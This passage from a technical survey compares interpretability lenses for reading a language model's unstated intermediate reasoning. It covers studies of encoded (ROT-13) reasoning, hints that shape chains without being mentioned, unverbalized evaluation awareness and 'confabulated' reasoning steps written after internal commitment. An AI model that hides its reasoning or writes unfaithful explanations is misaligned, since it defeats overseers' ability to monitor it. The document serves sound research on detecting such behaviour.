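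Answers longer than one token are also hard to read with the lens. Qwen and Gemma models split numbers into digits, so 18 is "1" followed by "8". Just before the answer, the lens can show at most a "1", which is also the first digit of 14 and of the 16 in the question. The researcher can supply the "1" and read the next position, but then half the answer is already in the model's input. Many studies avoid this problem by using multiple-choice questions, though researchers can learn little from the letter "B" about how the model reached its answer.

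*Silent Dissent* (2026) looked for traces of an original premise in agents that had given in to a majority. The entities it searched for often had names of several words, so it took the first token of each content word, used whichever ranked highest, and discarded any token that two candidates shared. This is sensible, but a name with three content words has three chances to rank well, so comparisons between long and short names need a baseline.

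Some models also change their logits before softmax. Gemma 2 replaces each logit z with 30 × tanh(z/30), which keeps it between −30 and 30. Logits of 40 and 30 become about 26.1 and 22.8, so the odds between the two tokens fall from about 22,000 to 1 to about 26 to 1. Leaving out this soft cap keeps the ranking correct but makes the probabilities badly overconfident, which again moves the point of answer commitment.

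Finally, the model may not use what the researcher can read. A layer might represent "18" in a direction that later layers don't use, or that they overwrite before it has any effect. Settling this requires an intervention, such as deleting the direction to see whether the answer changes, or activation patching, which copies internal states from one run into another.

### Correcting the coordinates with the tuned lens

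*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) tackles the mismatch between layers by learning a correction. Each layer gets its own matrix A and vector b:

tuned(h(ℓ)) = softmax(W_U · norm(A(ℓ)·h(ℓ) + b(ℓ)))

The model itself stays frozen. Training adjusts only A and b, so that the readout comes as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

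KL(p, q) = Σ p(w) × log(p(w) / q(w)), summing over all tokens w

Here p is the final prediction and q is the readout. The divergence is 0 when the two are identical. In the table above, the plain logit lens has a divergence of 1.07 at layer 1, 0.50 at layer 2 and 0 at layer 3. A tuned lens would be trained to reduce the first two numbers.

On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens and had less bias towards particular tokens. This makes it better for measuring how early the model's output becomes predictable. But the lens is trained to predict the output by any means that a linear correction allows. If problems about ducks usually had the answer 18, the lens could learn to turn "ducks" into "18", even in layers before the model has done any arithmetic.

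Anthropic's researchers found something similar on prompts with a hidden intermediate step. The tuned lens tended to skip the step and show the final answer, and they considered it less useful than the plain logit lens for finding such steps. The two assessments are compatible, since one is about predicting the output and the other is about finding what came before it. But the bias is a problem for a study of written reasoning because it makes the answer appear earlier, which is also what one would expect to see if the written steps were unnecessary.

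### Patchscopes

Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced Patchscopes in 2024. Their method has the model describe its own internal state, in three steps:

1. Run the model on the original text and save the state at one layer and position.
2. Run it on a second prompt that contains a placeholder, and overwrite the placeholder's state with the saved one.
3. Let the model continue, and read what it writes.

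The second prompt might be a list of identical pairs, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello", followed by the placeholder. A model that continues the pattern should write out whatever the inserted state represents. The output can span multiple tokens, which solves the problem of long answers. The logit lens is a special case in which the saved state goes straight into the last layer.

The drawback is that the model keeps computing after the transfer. If a state from "16 − 7 = 9" is inserted at layer 10 of a 40-layer model, thirty layers can still process it. If the second prompt asks how much money the eggs bring in, those layers may compute the answer, 18, after the transfer. A prompt that only asks the model to repeat what it was given is safer. Even then, a failure may mean that the state didn't fit its new context.

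### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on internal states with known labels. A linear probe computes

P(label) = softmax(W·h + b)

where W and b are learned. To find out when a model knows that the answer to a multiple-choice question is B, the researcher collects states from thousands of questions, labels each with the model's eventual answer and trains the probe to predict the label. The classes can be anything the researcher can label, so there is no need for a matching token. In return, the probe can find only what someone thought to label.

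A linear probe uses the state at one position, while an attention probe combines the states at many positions. It learns a query vector q, gives each position i a weight proportional to exp(q·h(i)), and classifies the weighted average of the states. These weights are separate from those of the model's own attention heads. An attention probe suits long reasoning because the relevant position may vary between problems. But once the model has written "so the answer is B", the probe can read the answer from that sentence, so its later readings aren't very informative.

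Because a probe has thousands of numbers to work with, it may also find a pattern that predicts the label by coincidence but plays no part in the model's computation. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this by training the same kind of probe on random labels. If it does almost as well, its success with the real labels reflects the probe's own ability to fit labels more than anything about the model.

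### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), published by Anthropic in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The lens measures a layer's effect on the output by looking at how a small change to the residual stream at that layer changes the last layer.

For a small enough nudge, the response is close to linear, and a matrix called the Jacobian describes it. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final state per unit of change in one number of the earlier state. The exact matrix depends on the prompt and position, because a transformer isn't linear. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average it:

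J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The average covers a thousand prompts, every position t and every position t′ from t onwards. Averaging removes whatever is specific to one prompt and leaves the typical effect. The readout is then

J-lens(h(ℓ)) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(ℓ)·h(ℓ)))

If J is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, this is the logit lens. In the toy model with swapped axes, J would be the matrix that swaps them back. It turns (3, 0) into (0, 3). The readout then gives "18" a probability of 0.91, whereas the logit lens gave "9" a probability of 0.95.

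The J-lens isn't trained to match the model's predictions, so a direction that represents ducks doesn't cause the same problem. That direction gets a high score for "18" only if nudging it typically makes the model more likely to write "18". Because the average includes later positions, the lens can also detect words that the model may write several tokens ahead.

In one demonstration, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in lower layers, "nine" higher up and "seven" higher still. In the last few layers it showed "edly", the end of the word being copied. None of the arithmetic appeared in the model's output. When Gurnee and colleagues repeated the experiment with many categories and sums, the target almost never appeared in the lens readout unless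 the prompt mentioned it. This baseline matters because a list of top tokens at dozens of layers and positions offers many chances to find a plausible number by accident.

They also tested whether the model uses these directions. When the model had to think of a sport and name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. Swapping the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby". Across categories, such swaps brought the new word into the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials.

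On average, a concept's J-lens directions accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation in the model's internal representation of that concept. Yet swapping that part worked in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest worked in 5%. The J-lens therefore seems to find the part of a concept that the model can put into words. It may miss much of the model's other computation, including some that affects the answer.

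The J-lens has other limits for reading numbers. It has one direction per token, so "18" raises the same difficulty as before in models that split digits. Its readouts in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts the useful range in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 38% to 92% of the depth, which would be layers 15 to 37 of a 40-layer model. Competing candidates can also appear together. When the model silently counted a line of 40 characters, "forty" appeared alongside 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty".

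### Does the J-lens work on open models?

Claude's weights aren't public, so the method's value for most researchers depends on replications. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written by an outside researcher at Anthropic's request, reproduced the core claims on Qwen3.6-27B, where both lenses worked but the J-lens worked better. *JLence*, a project that rebuilt the method from its description, ran it on Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its Jacobians matched the measured effects of nudging the state to within 1% to 2%. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* page offers ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest of which is a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

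*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives one of the clearest side-by-side comparisons of the logit lens and the Jacobian lens (J-lens). In one example, a model prompted to think of a sport without naming it wrote about a boot hitting a sphere. At layer 42, the J-lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens applied to the same state gave punctuation at about 0.001. In Huginn-0125, a model that runs the same layers repeatedly, the logit lens already showed the right word weakly, and the J-lens only made it clearer. The examples were chosen to be characteristic, so they are better evidence that these differences can occur than of how often they do.

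The main negative result comes from *J-lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, where the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers, whether fitted on 30 text sequences or 150. Too little data probably doesn't explain this, since *Silent Dissent* fitted its main Gemma lens on only 100 sequences, and *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of lenses for eight open models, used 25 prompts for each. Model size seems a better guess, because the smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and may do little intermediate work that differs from predicting the next word.

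The lens also has to match the exact model. *Silent Dissent* refitted its Gemma lens because the ready-made one was fitted to the base model, before instruction training. A lens fitted to the original Qwen or Llama may likewise be inaccurate for the distilled R1 models. Even a correctly matched lens usually reflects average effects in ordinary web text, which is quite unlike long passages of arithmetic in which a model checks its own work.

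### Comparing the lenses

By late 2026 there were enough variants that *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) arranged them in a family tree. The guide recommends WorkspaceBench, a benchmark for these lenses, as a description of the tasks a good lens should handle. Most comparisons so far come from the people who built the lenses. They use similar tests, in which the model gets a question with an unstated intermediate step and the evaluators check whether that step appears near the top of the readout.

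*R-lens: Making J-lens More Faithful on Early Layers* is the most detailed of these. The R-lens is a J-lens that calculates the Jacobian differently. To limit the errors that build up as the calculation works backwards through the layers, it treats some factors as constants, including the number that each normalisation divides by. The test questions included "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is", where the hidden step is "Mars". The score at each layer was the share of cases in which the hidden word ranked in the top ten.

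The R-lens beat the J-lens on all but the smallest models, and the gap grew with model size. For a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, on the word "sushi", while the J-lens first showed it at layer 14. On the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, and the J-lens never showed it at that position. The choice of lens alone made a 12-layer difference in the sushi example, which matters for any claim about the depth at which a model works something out.

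An early readout might reflect only association, since "sushi" is associated with "Japan" whatever the question is. To check, the researchers deleted each lens's direction for the hidden word just before the end of 30 such questions and sampled eight answers to each. On nearly all the models, deleting the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than deleting the J-lens or logit-lens direction. This is good evidence that the R-lens directions are closer to what the model uses, although 30 questions is a small set.

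They also trained linear probes to tell ten concepts apart, such as ten famous athletes, and used the first layer where the probes reached at least 99% accuracy as a rough limit on how early a lens could succeed. The R-lens usually came closer to this limit than the J-lens, and for landmarks it succeeded at an earlier layer than the probes. The limit is therefore not strict, since a probe can evidently reach 99% accuracy later than a lens succeeds.

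Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, extended the earlier lenses with the J++ lens, which includes the R-lens changes. It sorts the states at each layer into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster and learns which clusters to ignore, because some positions add mostly noise. It also filters out spurious tokens afterwards, which makes a readout look cleaner but reveals nothing new about the model. In their tests, the J++ lens found hidden steps more reliably than either predecessor, though they describe the work as preliminary.

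Results can depend as much on how someone scores a lens as on the lens itself. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the J-lens to predict whether a model would go on to write a particular marker. The score was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case with the marker ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing. With the same model and lens, the median AUC over four sets of prompts was 0.531 using Anthropic's word list and 0.717 using a longer one. On real chatbot conversations, the longer list reached 0.821, compared with 0.562 for an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe internal states in words.

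The plain logit lens works better than its known faults suggest. Gurnee and colleagues found that it agrees closely with the J-lens in the last several layers and captures much of the same structure, though somewhat less reliably. A model's next-token prediction also usually stabilizes in the later layers, so a study that reads the answer just before the model writes it loses little by using the logit lens.

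### Matching the readout to the question

Reading the final answer in the middle of the reasoning is harder. After "16 − 7 =", the correct next token is "9". The logit lens estimates the next token, so it should show "9" even if the model has already worked out the final answer, 18. The absence of "18" at that point is therefore not evidence that the model still needs the remaining steps.

A researcher can get around this by cutting the reasoning off and adding "The answer is", so that the next token is the answer. This combines the logit lens with the early answering test from the previous section and shares that test's weakness, which is that the model may compute 18 only in response to the added words. With the J-lens or a probe, the researcher can look for 18 without changing the text. However, the J-lens also picks up numbers that the model is only likely to mention, and a probe picks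 up anything that predicts the answer, such as the type of problem. These errors are different enough that it helps to check whether two readouts agree on the same reasoning trace.

| Readout | What it assumes | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The layer uses roughly the same coordinates as the last one | At what depth does the answer appear, just before the model writes it? |
| Direct logit attribution | The part's effect goes straight to the output | Did attention or a feedforward network supply the answer? |
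| Tuned lens | Whatever predicts the output is worth showing | How early can an observer predict the next token? |
| Patchscopes | The state keeps its meaning in another prompt | What does a state represent, if it takes several tokens to say? |
| Linear or attention probe | The labels capture the right property, and the probe hasn't learned a shortcut | At what step can an observer predict the final choice? |
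| J-lens and its variants | Average effects in ordinary text hold for this prompt too | Which unwritten intermediate results does the model hold at a reasoning token? |

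## What the layers show at reasoning tokens and at the answer

A lens gives a reading at every layer, so it can help show which parts of a model do what while the model reasons and answers. Models have different numbers of layers, so the results are easier to compare as percentages of depth. Layer 16, for example, is at 50% depth in a 32-layer model but 20% in an 80-layer one.

### A change of function halfway up

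In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2 7B reasoning problems about made-up categories. For example, the model might be told that every blick is a dorf, every dorf is green and Max is a blick. It can't have memorised any facts about blicks, so it has to connect the statements to conclude that Max is green.

Dutta and colleagues found that the function of the model's layers changes around layer 16 of 32. Attention heads that move information between related categories, such as from "dorf" to "blick", appear in the lower half, and heads that write the answer token appear in the upper half. The survey *Beyond Accuracy* (2024) describes a matching change in the vectors. In the lower half, the vectors are biased towards what the model learned in training, and in the upper half they shift abruptly towards what the prompt implies.

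A lower layer may still be processing the prompt when the logit lens shows only a common continuation there, since the attention heads that connect the categories are in the same layers.

Dutta and colleagues also found that several pathways produce the answer in parallel. *Beyond Accuracy* contrasts this with earlier work by Hou and colleagues, who found a more orderly step-by-step process inside GPT-2 and LLaMA. If the pathways are parallel, one could copy an answer from the written reasoning while another derives it from the question, and there may be no single layer at which the model reaches the answer.

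### Numbers beneath the dots

Lanham and colleagues found that a row of dots didn't help their assistant, but a model can learn to use dots if it is trained on them. Bharadwaj (2024), in *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a tiny model (4 layers, 34 million parameters) from scratch. It had to decide whether any three of seven three-digit codes add up to zero in every column, counting only the last digit of each sum. The codes 152, 437 and 521 do, because each column adds up to 10. Half of the training examples contained written reasoning, and the other half had dots in its place.

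When the model wrote dots, the logit lens mostly showed numbers at layers 1 and 2, including intermediate results. Dots began to appear at layer 3 and dominated layer 4, where the numbers often ranked second. Bharadwaj concludes that the model calculates in its lower layers and then overwrites the results with dots. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these tools for non-experts, warns more generally that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10.

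Bharadwaj then tried to recover the reasoning by replacing each top-ranked dot with the highest-ranked other token. The resulting chains led to the right True or False far more often than chains in which random tokens replaced the dots. However, each recovered token becomes part of the model's input, so after a few of them the model is continuing a written chain like those that made up half its training data. The result therefore shows that the model can write out the reasoning, but not that it was doing the same reasoning while it wrote dots.

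The layer readings avoid this problem because Bharadwaj took them while the model was writing dots. But a number ranked second could be left over from the mixed training, in which the same question could lead to either numbers or dots. Finding numbers ranked below the dots in a model trained only on dots would be more convincing, as would an experiment that overwrites the states at those positions.

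### Reading reasoning in a cipher

Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, ran a similar test on a much larger model. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama version of DeepSeek-R1 to reason in ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "state" becomes "fgngr". The final answers stayed in English. They trained the model on 85,500 responses whose reasoning they had converted to ROT-13.

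The 50 test questions asked for the capital of the state where a famous person was born or died. The model answered 72% correctly. The encoded reasoning named the right person in 73.5% of cases and the right state in 83.7%, allowing for spelling mistakes.

In the middle to late layers, the logit lens often showed the English word that the model was about to write in cipher. Readings were most accurate around layer 58 of 80 (73% of depth). Cipher text breaks into many short tokens, so the lens could show a whole English word while the model was still spelling it out.

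Fang and Marks used this to build a decoder:

1. Read the top token at layer 58 for every position, and drop repeats.
2. Have a small Llama model turn the resulting string into readable prose.
3. Have a larger Llama model compare the prose with the true reasoning and score the match from 0 to 10.

Layer 58 scored much higher than layer 40. Averaging layers 54 to 62 improved the score very little, but dropping low-confidence tokens improved it a lot. For a question about the US president in 1905, the layer 40 transcript was mostly noise with "Roosevelt" scattered through it. The filtered layer 58 transcript included "Roosevelt was indeed born New York City" and the correct capital, Albany.

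Fang and Marks call the method unsupervised because the decoder never receives the key to the cipher. But they chose layer 58 by comparing the readings with the true translations, which nobody would have for an unknown code. This is probably a minor problem, since someone could try every layer and keep the one that gives the most sensible English.

A bigger limitation is how the model learned the cipher. It already reasoned in English, and the light fine-tuning left the embedding and unembedding unchanged, so it could easily learn the cipher by still forming English words and converting them in layers near the output. A model that developed its own code through reinforcement learning might never form the English words, as Fang and Marks acknowledge. The result is encouraging for simple ciphers that someone teaches a model, but it is much weaker evidence about codes that develop on their own.

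They also measured how closely the model's states resembled its state for a particular person or place, such as Sally Ride. This comparison worked best around layer 20, nearly 40 layers below the logit lens's best layer. The layer where a lens reads a concept best may therefore be only where the concept takes a form close to output, and not where the model first represents it. In the cipher model, as in Bharadwaj's, the last layers then turned that content into the required format.

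### Hint words in chains that don't mention the hint

The same kind of reading might reveal an influence that the written reasoning leaves out. Zaman and Srivastava looked for this in models that had switched to a hinted answer. They kept only chains with no hint words, such as "Stanford" and "professor" for the professor hint. They normalised the output of each attention block and applied the unembedding to that, rather than to the whole residual stream. This is closer to direct logit attribution than to the ordinary logit lens. It suits the question fairly well, because the hint is in the prompt and only attention can bring information from there to a later position, but it misses anything the feedforward networks contribute.

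They marked every position where a hint word was among the top five tokens at any layer, and examined the nine tokens centred on it. Hint words tended to surface in five contexts:

- near the word "answer" in the reasoning
- in the phrase that prompts the model for its final answer
- at contrasts such as "however" and "on the other hand"
- at phrases that refer back, such as "considering these"
- at the numbers that open each step of a list

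Zaman and Srivastava find the last context the most intriguing, because it suggests that the hint shapes the structure of the explanation from the start. In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, the scores of the professor hint's words had two distinct peaks between layers 20 and 25 in nearly all contexts and datasets.

The double peak doesn't seem to be general. Llama-3-8B had one main peak with the metadata hint, and so did Qwen3-32B with the professor and metadata hints. The patterns in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.3-70B varied between tasks and hints. With the metadata hint, Gemma showed none of the five patterns on two of the three datasets.

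The data selection also guarantees part of the result, because the curves include only words that reached the top five at some layer, so every curve must be high at some point. With 28 layers and five places per layer, each position offers 140 chances for a hint word to appear. Suppose four tokens count as hint words, the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, and a chain is 150 tokens long. Even if random tokens filled every place, about 48% of chains would contain at least one match.

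Attention outputs aren't random, and neighbouring layers often resemble each other, so the true rate of accidental matches could be quite different. Counting the same words in chains the model writes without the hint would measure that rate. The five contexts need a baseline too. Nearly every chain about a multiple-choice question contains the word "answer", and many contain numbered steps, so these contexts would turn up often even if the matches were spread evenly over the text.

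A further problem is that the normalisation rescales every attention output to a standard size, so a block that writes almost nothing can get the same scores as one that writes a great deal. The peaks show which direction the attention output points in, but not how much it adds to the residual stream. On their own, they are weak evidence that the hint has an effect in chains that don't mention it. Zaman and Srivastava's causal mediation analysis is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the lens.

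### Middle layers or late layers

Two studies from 2026 looked for signs of reasoning in general, and seem to disagree about where they are strongest.

Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, studied maths reasoning by Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-31B. GPT-5 labelled passages with one of eight operations, such as recalling a formula, breaking the problem into parts or doing arithmetic. A probe that classified the operations from the models' internal states worked best in the middle layers.

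In the early layers, the signal came mostly from a few telling tokens. By the middle layers, it had spread across the passage, and the same word's vector varied with the operation around it. In the final layer, occurrences of the word in different operations were more mixed again. When Jeong and colleagues blocked attention to the 30 tokens before a passage, the signal at its first token weakened, so the model was using the preceding reasoning to represent the kind of step it was starting.

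The researchers checked whether simpler cues could explain the result. For Qwen3-8B, the probe had an AUC of 0.937, compared with 0.849 for a classifier that used only the words in the passage and 0.718 for one that used only its position. GPT-5's labels matched the majority human label for 76% of 84 sampled passages, so some of the training labels were probably wrong.

The word classifier is a weak comparison, though, because it ignores word order. GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the text, so a good reader can identify the operations without access to the model's internals. The probe may therefore detect that the model recognises a passage as arithmetic, whether or not it is doing that arithmetic. The results on mistakes fit this explanation. In chains that ended in a wrong answer, the probe's AUC was 0.955 on passages with factual errors and 0.971 on comparable passages without them.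 Running the probe while a model reads another model's reasoning would show how much of the signal comes from reading alone.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, found the strongest signs of reasoning in roughly the last quarter of the layers. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. At each layer, they picked the features that were most active when the model reasoned before answering, compared with when it answered directly. In the late layers, these features became much more active, and the norm of the hidden state (the length of its vector) also grew much larger. Across layers and models, the correlation between feature activity and the norm was 0.84 to 0.88.

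These results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues measured the vectors' lengths, whereas Jeong and colleagues scaled every vector to the same length before fitting their probe. The kind of step can be easiest to tell from the vector's direction in the middle layers, even if the vector is longest near the top.

The length is also a doubtful measure of how hard a model is reasoning. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so its vectors usually get longer with depth, whatever the text. A sparse autoencoder's activations also tend to grow with the length of the vector it breaks down. Zhang and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that the squared length roughly equals the sum of all the squared activations, including those unrelated to reasoning. Because both quantities tend to grow with depth, they will correlate even when the model is only copying text.

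The comparison within layers is better evidence. At the same layer, vectors were longer when the model reasoned than when it answered directly, and the gap widened in later layers. But the two kinds of response also contain different words, which could account for some of the gap.

### Was the answer fixed by layer 7?

Basu and Chakraborty draw the boldest conclusion from layer readings. They ran 15 GSM8K problems through the smallest distilled R1 model, R1-Qwen-1.5B, which has 28 layers. The logit lens's top token stabilised at layer 7, a quarter of the way up. Similarity between the states at the reasoning tokens and the state at the answer token peaked at layer 26. They conclude that information from the reasoning arrived only near the top, after the model had determined its answer, and that this is consistent with the reasoning rationalising an answer retrieved from memory.

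This confuses layer depth with reasoning steps. By the answer position, the model has already written its reasoning, so the attention block in any of the first seven layers could copy the answer from the last line of that reasoning. Lanham and colleagues studied early answering by cutting the reasoning short, so they measured it across reasoning steps rather than layers. Basu and Chakraborty nevertheless say that the result quantifies the early answering that Lanham and colleagues described.

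The similarity result doesn't rescue the argument. Basu and Chakraborty used cosine similarity, which measures whether two vectors point in the same direction:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

A peak similarity of 0.635 at layer 26 doesn't show when information from the reasoning arrived. Suppose the first number in each vector is a large component that all positions share, the second encodes "18" at a reasoning token, and the third encodes something unrelated at the answer token. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a similarity of 0.99, although no information has passed between them. Now suppose there is no shared component, and a head copies "18" from the second number at the reasoning token to the third at the answer token. The vectors are then (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and their similarity is 0 even after the copy.

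The layer 7 figure is also hard to interpret. Basu and Chakraborty don't state where in the text they took the reading or what counted as stable. Qwen models split numbers into digits, so a reading just before the answer could show no more than the first digit. The logit lens is also least reliable in the early layers.

Other studies put the change much higher up. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, applied the logit lens to four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters as they answered multiple-choice questions without written reasoning. They looked for the layer where the model's eventual choice rose most sharply in the ranking of the options:

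| Model | Layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 56% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 63% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 69% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 80% |

Before this layer, the lens's top option was usually about as accurate as a random guess. On a set of commonsense questions, Qwen's accuracy rose from 26% before the layer to 87% after it. The layer was nearly the same across datasets, and fine-tuning moved it little or not at all. The jump was less sharp when the options were labeled with Roman numerals instead of letters.

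"Hard decision" describes Qwen better than Llama. On science questions that require combining several facts, Llama's accuracy was 59% after its decision layer but 74% at the end, so later layers changed many answers. The readings also cover only the option letters, and a model could compute the content of an answer well before it selects the matching letter.

These models answered without written reasoning, which could explain some of the difference from layer 7, since copying an answer should take fewer layers than working one out. But Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also looked briefly at Qwen writing out solutions to GSM8K problems. The top token again settled around layer 25 at the 10th, 50th, 100th and 200th tokens, though the pattern was less clear. This makes layer 7 look unusual even for a Qwen model, and with only 15 problems, that result could easily be specific to the sample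 or the scoring rule.

Information from the reasoning could arrive in late layers and still be necessary for the answer. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) asked Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They then replaced the residual stream at "Dallas" with the one from a run of the same prompt about Oakland. This changed the answer at any layer up to 24 but had no effect from layer 25 on. Replacing the residual stream at the last token showed the opposite pattern. The information from the city therefore reached the last token about three quarters of the way through the layers, and the model needed it to answer.

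The same experiment shows how much a reading depends on the lens. Across 25 such questions, the J-lens first showed the US state at the city's position at a median of layer 7, compared with layer 22 for the logit lens. At the last token, the J-lens usually showed the state (around layer 23) before the capital (around layer 27), which looks like two steps of reasoning within a single forward pass.

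For cities outside the US, the J-lens showed the capital no later than the country in 77% of cases, which suggests that the model had memorised a direct link from city to capital.

A readable word may also play no part in the answer. When Zahedi and colleagues replaced "Texas" with "California" at the city's position, and made the equivalent swap for other cities, the model gave the new state's capital in 92% of cases. The same swap at the last token worked in at most 8% of cases, although "Texas" was just as readable there. For the Dallas question, the last-token swap made the model answer "California" instead of a capital.

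Changing the last line of the reasoning to "9 × 2 = 20" and repeating the reading at the answer position would directly test Basu and Chakraborty's conclusion. If the early layers then show the first digit of 20, the model is taking its answer from that line. If they still show the first digit of 18, it is getting the answer from somewhere else, such as the question or an earlier step.

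## When the answer becomes readable as the reasoning unfolds

Researchers take a reading after each step of the written reasoning to find out how early the answer becomes readable, because layer readings at one position can't show this.

### Comparing the lens with the text

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, took such readings from nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on seven sets of problems. They split each chain into steps and used the logit lens at the end of each step to read the probability of the correct answer. They counted the model as committed if that probability was above 0.3. They also recorded whether the correct answer had appeared in the text so far.

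Their agreement score is the share of steps at which the two records match, meaning both are "yes" or both are "no". Their timing gap is the number of steps between internal commitment and the written answer. Here is an example with five steps:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens probability of the answer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Committed (above 0.3)? | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
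| Answer written yet? | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Match? | yes | no | no | no | yes |

The records match at 2 of 5 steps, so the agreement score is 0.4. The model commits at step 2 and writes the answer at step 5, so the gap is 3 steps. With a threshold of 0.5, the score would be 0.6 and the gap 2 steps. But in Li and colleagues' data, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 changed the average score by less than 0.003, which suggests that few steps had probabilities in that range.

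Overall, the lens and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps. The type of problem mattered more than the model:

| Problems | Average agreement | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProsQA (finding a path through made-up categories) | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge questions) | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| PrOntoQA (logic with made-up categories) | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
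| Logical deduction | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

A low score doesn't show whether the internal answer or the written one came first. On MMLU-Pro the timing gaps were mostly negative, meaning the correct answer appeared in the text before the lens showed it. That can easily happen by accident if the text label counts any appearance of the answer, because a model that goes through the options one by one mentions the right one early. Similarly, if the answer to the egg problem were 3, the line "3 + 4 = 7" would count as reaching it.

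The MMLU-Pro scores also fall into two clusters, with four models at about 0.9 and five at 0.25 or less. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.897, while the R1 model distilled into the same architecture scored 0.231. A split this clean looks more like a difference in how the models format their answers than in how they reason. The MMLU-Pro gap also accounts for most of the apparent effect of R1's training at this size. Across all seven sets, the R1 version scored 0.106 lower than Qwen2.5-32B, but without MMLU-Pro the difference was only 0.012.

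Another problem is that the lens tracks the correct answer even when the model ends up giving a wrong one. If the correct answer never appears in the lens or the text, every step counts as a match and the chain scores a perfect 1.0, even though the model could have settled on its wrong answer in the first line.

This may be why GPQA-Diamond, the hardest science set, has the highest agreement. In a separate experiment on 40 of its questions, Llama-3.1-8B got none right on its first attempt and Qwen3.5-9B got 10% right, yet both had agreement scores of about 0.78. But Li and colleagues found higher agreement in correct chains than in incorrect ones for Llama and an R1 model, so errors don't raise every score.

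### Do the models keep writing after they have settled?

Li and colleagues sorted 168,302 mismatch events into five types. The most common, at 58.0%, was what they call confabulated steps, where the model has supposedly settled on its answer but keeps writing what looks like reasoning. In one ProsQA chain, the lens gave R1-32B's answer a probability above 0.8 from the first step, and the model then wrote more than 30 further steps tracing paths between categories.

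The formal definition is broader than this description. A step counts as confabulated if the lens and the text disagree and the lens probability has changed by less than 0.02 since the step before. Suppose the correct option appears in the first line because the model is listing the options, while the lens probability stays at 0.01 for five steps. All five steps are mismatches, and the last four count as confabulated because the probability hasn't changed, even though the model hasn't committed to an answer.

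Li and colleagues' own breakdown suggests that this is common. They separately recorded whether the lens reached the answer at least two steps before the text did. A flat step after commitment almost always requires such a gap, because the model has to commit at one step, not change at the next and write the answer after that. But about 85% of the confabulated steps were in chains without this gap.

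They take this to mean that confabulated steps are more than a by-product of early commitment. More likely, most of these steps either have the opposite mismatch, where the answer is in the text but not in the lens, or come from chains that never state the correct answer. Flat steps in chains with clear early commitment would then make up about 15% of the 58%, or roughly 8% of all mismatch events.

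The other categories are hard to interpret separately because they overlap. "Contradictory states", where the lens and the text disagree with high confidence, made up 15.5% of events, but their severity correlated at 0.94 with the severity of early commitment. In one audit, 68.4% of mismatched steps met the definition of more than one category.

### How well the result holds up

Li and colleagues ran unusually many checks. The tuned lens gave the same yes-or-no reading as the logit lens at 99% or more of steps. Patchscopes agreed with the logit lens at about 75% of steps, and in nearly all the disagreements, only Patchscopes detected the answer. The logit lens therefore seems to miss commitments more often than it falsely detects them.

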